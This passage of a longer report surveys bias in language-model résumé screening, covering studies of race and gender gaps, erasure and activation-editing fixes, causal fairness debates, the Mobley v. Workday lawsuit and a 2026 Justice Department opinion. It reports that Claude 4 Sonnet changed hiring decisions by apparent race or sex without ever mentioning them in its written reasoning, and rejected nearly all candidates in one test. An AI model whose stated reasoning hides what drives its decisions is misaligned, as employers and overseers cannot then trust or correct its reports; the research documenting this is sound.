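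Finally, a model's answer depends on the rest of the text it receives. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied the job advert and kept the candidates' qualifications the same. Six small models gave women lower scores when the advert used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Scores for non-white candidates fell when the advert asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style". The profiles stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which real applications rarely do. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, so part of that effect may come from the type of job.

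### Gaps that returned with realistic details

The clearest evidence on context comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They started with two simple tests in which earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate prevented bias. One used real IT résumés with names that signalled race and sex. Karvonen and Marks confirmed the earlier result, finding racial gaps in interview rates below about two percentage points.

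They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, even with the instruction not to discriminate still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

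Small changes to the request affected the gap. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this second test, so the researchers used an older version instead.) They suspected that phrases in Meta's text such as "people from all backgrounds" might explain the direction of the bias, but deleting them made little difference.

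Company details do not always have such a large effect. Gao and colleagues named the firm and its location in every request and found race gaps of at most 3 points, though they did not describe the firm's culture. They also tested mostly different models, some of them newer.

An employer could not have discovered the bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the model never mentioned either one in its written reasoning.

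They also tested whether anonymising résumés would help. They removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a majority-white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college's name also conveys prestige and other things, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. The researchers got better evidence by altering how the models represent race.

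### Earlier attempts to erase a concept

Engineers had been trying to remove group information from language software since at least 2016. Much of this software then used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in these numbers that separated the words in pairs such as "he" and "she". They then removed the component along that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

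In their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that this correction mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards each sex in the original embedding and had a program sort the 1,000 words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% of the time after it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words with female associations. Removing one obvious signal left the information in the pattern of the others, as with the many weak clues in a loan application.

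In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and four colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, published a more thorough method called iterative null-space projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict sex from a weighted sum of the numbers, then removes the direction that the classifier used. It repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until linear classifiers can no longer predict sex.

A later method, LEACE, does this in a single step. It makes the average representation the same in every group while changing the representations as little as possible. Equal averages guarantee that no weighted sum of a representation's values can predict group membership better than giving everyone the same prediction, as measured by the usual error functions for fitting linear models.

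Making the groups' averages equal does not remove all the information about group membership. Suppose one number in the representation is −1 or +1, equally often, for members of group A and always 0 for members of group B. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has no difference to remove. But squaring the number gives 1 for group A and 0 for group B. A language model can perform operations of this kind, so it could still tell the groups apart.

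### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting the decision, a narrower aim than complete erasure. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation.

They began by running the model on short artificial texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and they averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction for the attribute. They divided each number in it by its usual variation, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u. The amount of u in an activation v is the product v·u, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The neutral midpoint is

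b = ½ × (m₁·u + m₂·u),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average activations. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u.

This sets the amount of u to b for every candidate and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer.

In an invented model with only two numbers per activation, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and b be 2. A résumé with a white name produces the activation (5, 0), which contains 3 units of u. The same résumé with a Black name produces (3.8, −1.6), which contains 1 unit. The edit brings both amounts to b by subtracting one unit of u from the first activation and adding one to the second. Both become (4.4, −0.8), so the model must treat the two candidates alike from then on. In a real model, the activations for two names also differ in other ways, so the edit brings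 them closer without making them identical.

A simpler edit would remove u completely, leaving (3.2, −2.4) in both cases, but the result may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because, in early tests, removing u completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

They tried the method on four models whose internal workings are publicly available. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and never reached 2.5, even with the realistic details. The edit also reduced the gaps between candidates from different colleges, although the researchers had found the race direction using texts without such résumés. This supports their view that the models had inferred race from the college.

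The result also avoids a difficulty in the research on race and X-rays, where detecting race in a model's features did not show that the model used it. Here, changing the race direction changed the decisions, so the models must have been using race. Some information about race probably remains in the models, so Gonen and Goldberg's criticism may still apply to what they encode, but an employer mainly needs the decisions not to depend on race.

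The edit reduced general ability only slightly for most models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three models and by 3.7 for the smallest. However, MMLU does not measure how well a model picks employees, and the study had no data on job performance and covered only Black and white candidates and two genders. Employers cannot apply the edit themselves to a commercial model they use over the internet, because they cannot access its activations.

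### Real applicants are not matched

Matched résumés are designed to show equal qualifications, so any systematic gap in how a model treats the versions is bias. With real applicants, a model that selects 40% of one group and 30% of another may be responding to differences in qualifications, to the applicants' identity, or to both.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, studied about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Their program removed names and other personal details before nine language models rated how well each candidate fitted the job. They counted a candidate as selected if a model's rating was at or above that model's median.

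Eight of the nine models failed the four-fifths rule when the researchers compared selection rates by race. GPT-4o, for example, selected 77% of Asian candidates and 59% of Native American ones. It selected 69% of white candidates and 66% of Black ones, a much smaller difference. Eightfold's own model selected every racial group at nearly the same rate and was also better at predicting which candidates had succeeded.

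The names had been removed, so the gaps in the language models' selection rates must have come from something else in the résumés. That could have been relevant experience or a proxy such as a college, and the selection rates do not show which. The nearly equal rates of Eightfold's model do not show that it is unbiased either, because they meet demographic parity whether or not the groups were equally qualified. The models were also scored against a label that counted candidates as successful if an employer had interviewed them on site, made them an offer or hired them, so a model could score well by repeating recruiters' prejudices.

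### Paths through qualifications and paths through identity

Some researchers have tried to divide such gaps by cause. Suppose a model gives applicants 10 extra points for a professional certificate, which 60% of group A and 40% of group B hold. It also takes 3 points from anyone whose name suggests group B. If nothing else differs, the gap in average scores is

10 × (0.60 − 0.40) + 3 = 5 points.

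Two points of the gap come from differences in a qualification, the certificate, and three come from applicants' identity. An audit with matched résumés would detect only the three points from identity, because the résumés in each pair either both list the certificate or both lack it.

In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and two colleagues proposed a requirement called counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

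Pr(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the person's group, X is everything else known about her, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision she would have received as a member of group a′. Changing her group also changes whatever group membership would have caused. If people in group B hold fewer certificates because their schools did not offer the course, some of them would have one if they belonged to a different group. The employer must therefore remove all five points. It could do this by scoring the ability and effort behind a certificate, allowing for how hard it was to obtain.

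Niki Kilbertus and colleagues published a more selective approach the same year. They let the analyst mark some variables as "resolving", meaning that group membership influences them in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example was graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate but applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. An analyst who treats department choice as resolving accepts the part of the gap that arises through it. If the certificate is resolving, the employer may keep the two points and must remove the three. A more recent data set, PopResume (2026), applies the same idea to résumés. Keita and colleagues describe it as separating disparities that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies.

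The calculation is straightforward once someone has decided which variables belong on which side. That decision is another form of the second condition for legitimate signal, acceptable use. If the employer itself ran the certificate course and mostly invited members of group A, many people would no longer accept the certificate as resolving, even though the scores and the number of certificates would be the same.

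Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ran into this problem with US census data. The method sorts a model's inputs into merit and protected proxies, gives everyone the same values for the proxies and checks whose result changes. Barach counted education, weekly working hours and type of employer as merit, and sex, race and being over 40 as protected. Correcting the affected decisions narrowed the gap in selection rates considerably, but not enough to meet the four-fifths standard.

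Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit inputs that still contain information about the protected groups. Another analyst could call the same gap a real difference in merit. For instance, women may work fewer paid hours because they do more childcare, and the data cannot show whether an employer should count that against them.

Barach also reports that the method identifies biased decisions very accurately, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because bias is both defined and detected by whether changing the proxies changes the result. The method can therefore show that the model's result depends on the chosen proxies, but not that the analyst chose the right ones.

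### Whether group membership is a switch

Causal definitions ask what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group. In a 2020 paper, Lily Hu, who also wrote the objection to calibration discussed earlier, and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that this question is often confused. A causal diagram represents sex as a separate item, with arrows leading from it to others such as education and occupation. The analyst changes sex and follows the arrows to see what else changes.

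Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that sex, as a social category, partly consists of things the diagram treats as its effects, such as how others expect a woman to behave, which jobs they consider suitable for her and how they interpret her choices. If so, an analyst cannot change a person's sex while holding these things fixed, or treat them simply as later consequences. For example, if an applicant captained the team at a women's college, it is unclear what the matching man's résumé should contain, and each answer depends on a view of what that experience indicates about her.

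The objection is weaker against audits with matched résumés, because researchers change a name, which is easy to do, rather than anyone's race. Observing how the model's output changes is enough to show that the name affects the decision. Interpreting that effect as racial bias requires further argument, because names also carry information about class, education and nationality, as Keita and colleagues acknowledge.

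The objection matters more when someone uses a causal model to divide a gap between real applicants, because the diagram may make a moral judgment look like a fact about cause and effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want people to argue openly about what a social category involves and which treatment of its members is fair. They don't give employers a formula to use instead, but an employer could still use a causal diagram to state its assumptions if it defends them on moral as well as statistical grounds.

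### Mobley v. Workday

Many of these questions have come up in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023, alleging that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

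Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so it was unclear whether employment law applied to it. Mobley argued that it had acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco allowed his claims to go ahead (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)).

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join a collective action under federal age discrimination law. She said the central issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on these applicants, and that evidence common to all of them could address it (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The ruling was preliminary, and the court looks more closely at whether the members' cases are similar enough once both sides have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

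In June 2026, Lin widened the case. She held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants from other states because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

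An employment gap is hard to classify because it may indicate how recent a person's experience is, but illness is also a common cause. Under the causal approach, the court would have to decide whether the gap counts as a qualification or as a sign of disability. So far, it has ruled only that the claim may proceed.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But qualifications can reveal protected traits, as the evidence from college names shows, so ignoring the traits themselves does not rule out bias. Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot easily check this because, Law360 reports, a judge ruled in mid-2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data.

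Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers, according to court filings that Sellers cites. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the collective and that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the members would have to sue individually. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

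### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

While the case was under way, the federal government attacked the doctrine at the centre of it, disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion requested by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The office concluded that the EEOC's long-standing guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. The Justice Department presented the opinion as carrying out the 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability.

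*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact suit, or discard them because of the candidates' race. It discarded them, and the Court held that this violated the ban on disparate treatment. Like the executive order, the Office argues that the threat of liability pushes employers into such choices. It adds that the government may not pressure others to discriminate in ways it could not itself.

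The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. An applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups, and that another available practice would be equally effective with a smaller gap.

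This is a much weaker test than the one the Supreme Court applied in *Griggs*. Duke Power might have passed it just by believing that a diploma requirement would improve its workforce. The company could still have lost, since it introduced its aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, which suggests intent to discriminate. A résumé-screening model with no such history would be much harder to challenge.

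The opinion does not bind the courts and cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026)). *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes it as binding only the EEOC. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive branch opinion cannot repeal a statute. The opinion also interprets only Title VII, whereas the collective action against Workday relies on the separate age discrimination law. Its reasoning could matter more to race and sex claims if judges adopt it.

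The Office also regards a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the employer adopted it to change the racial balance. Under this view, an employer who chose one screening model over another because it narrowed the gap in selection rates would risk a discrimination claim. The edit that Karvonen and Marks propose is easier to defend, because it makes a model respond less to race and sets no target for how many people from each group should pass. In their tests, it would mostly have helped white and male candidates, whom Title VII also protects.

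Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. The economists and lawyers it interviewed still advised companies to keep monitoring their hiring tools, because a company that is sued will need the data to defend itself.
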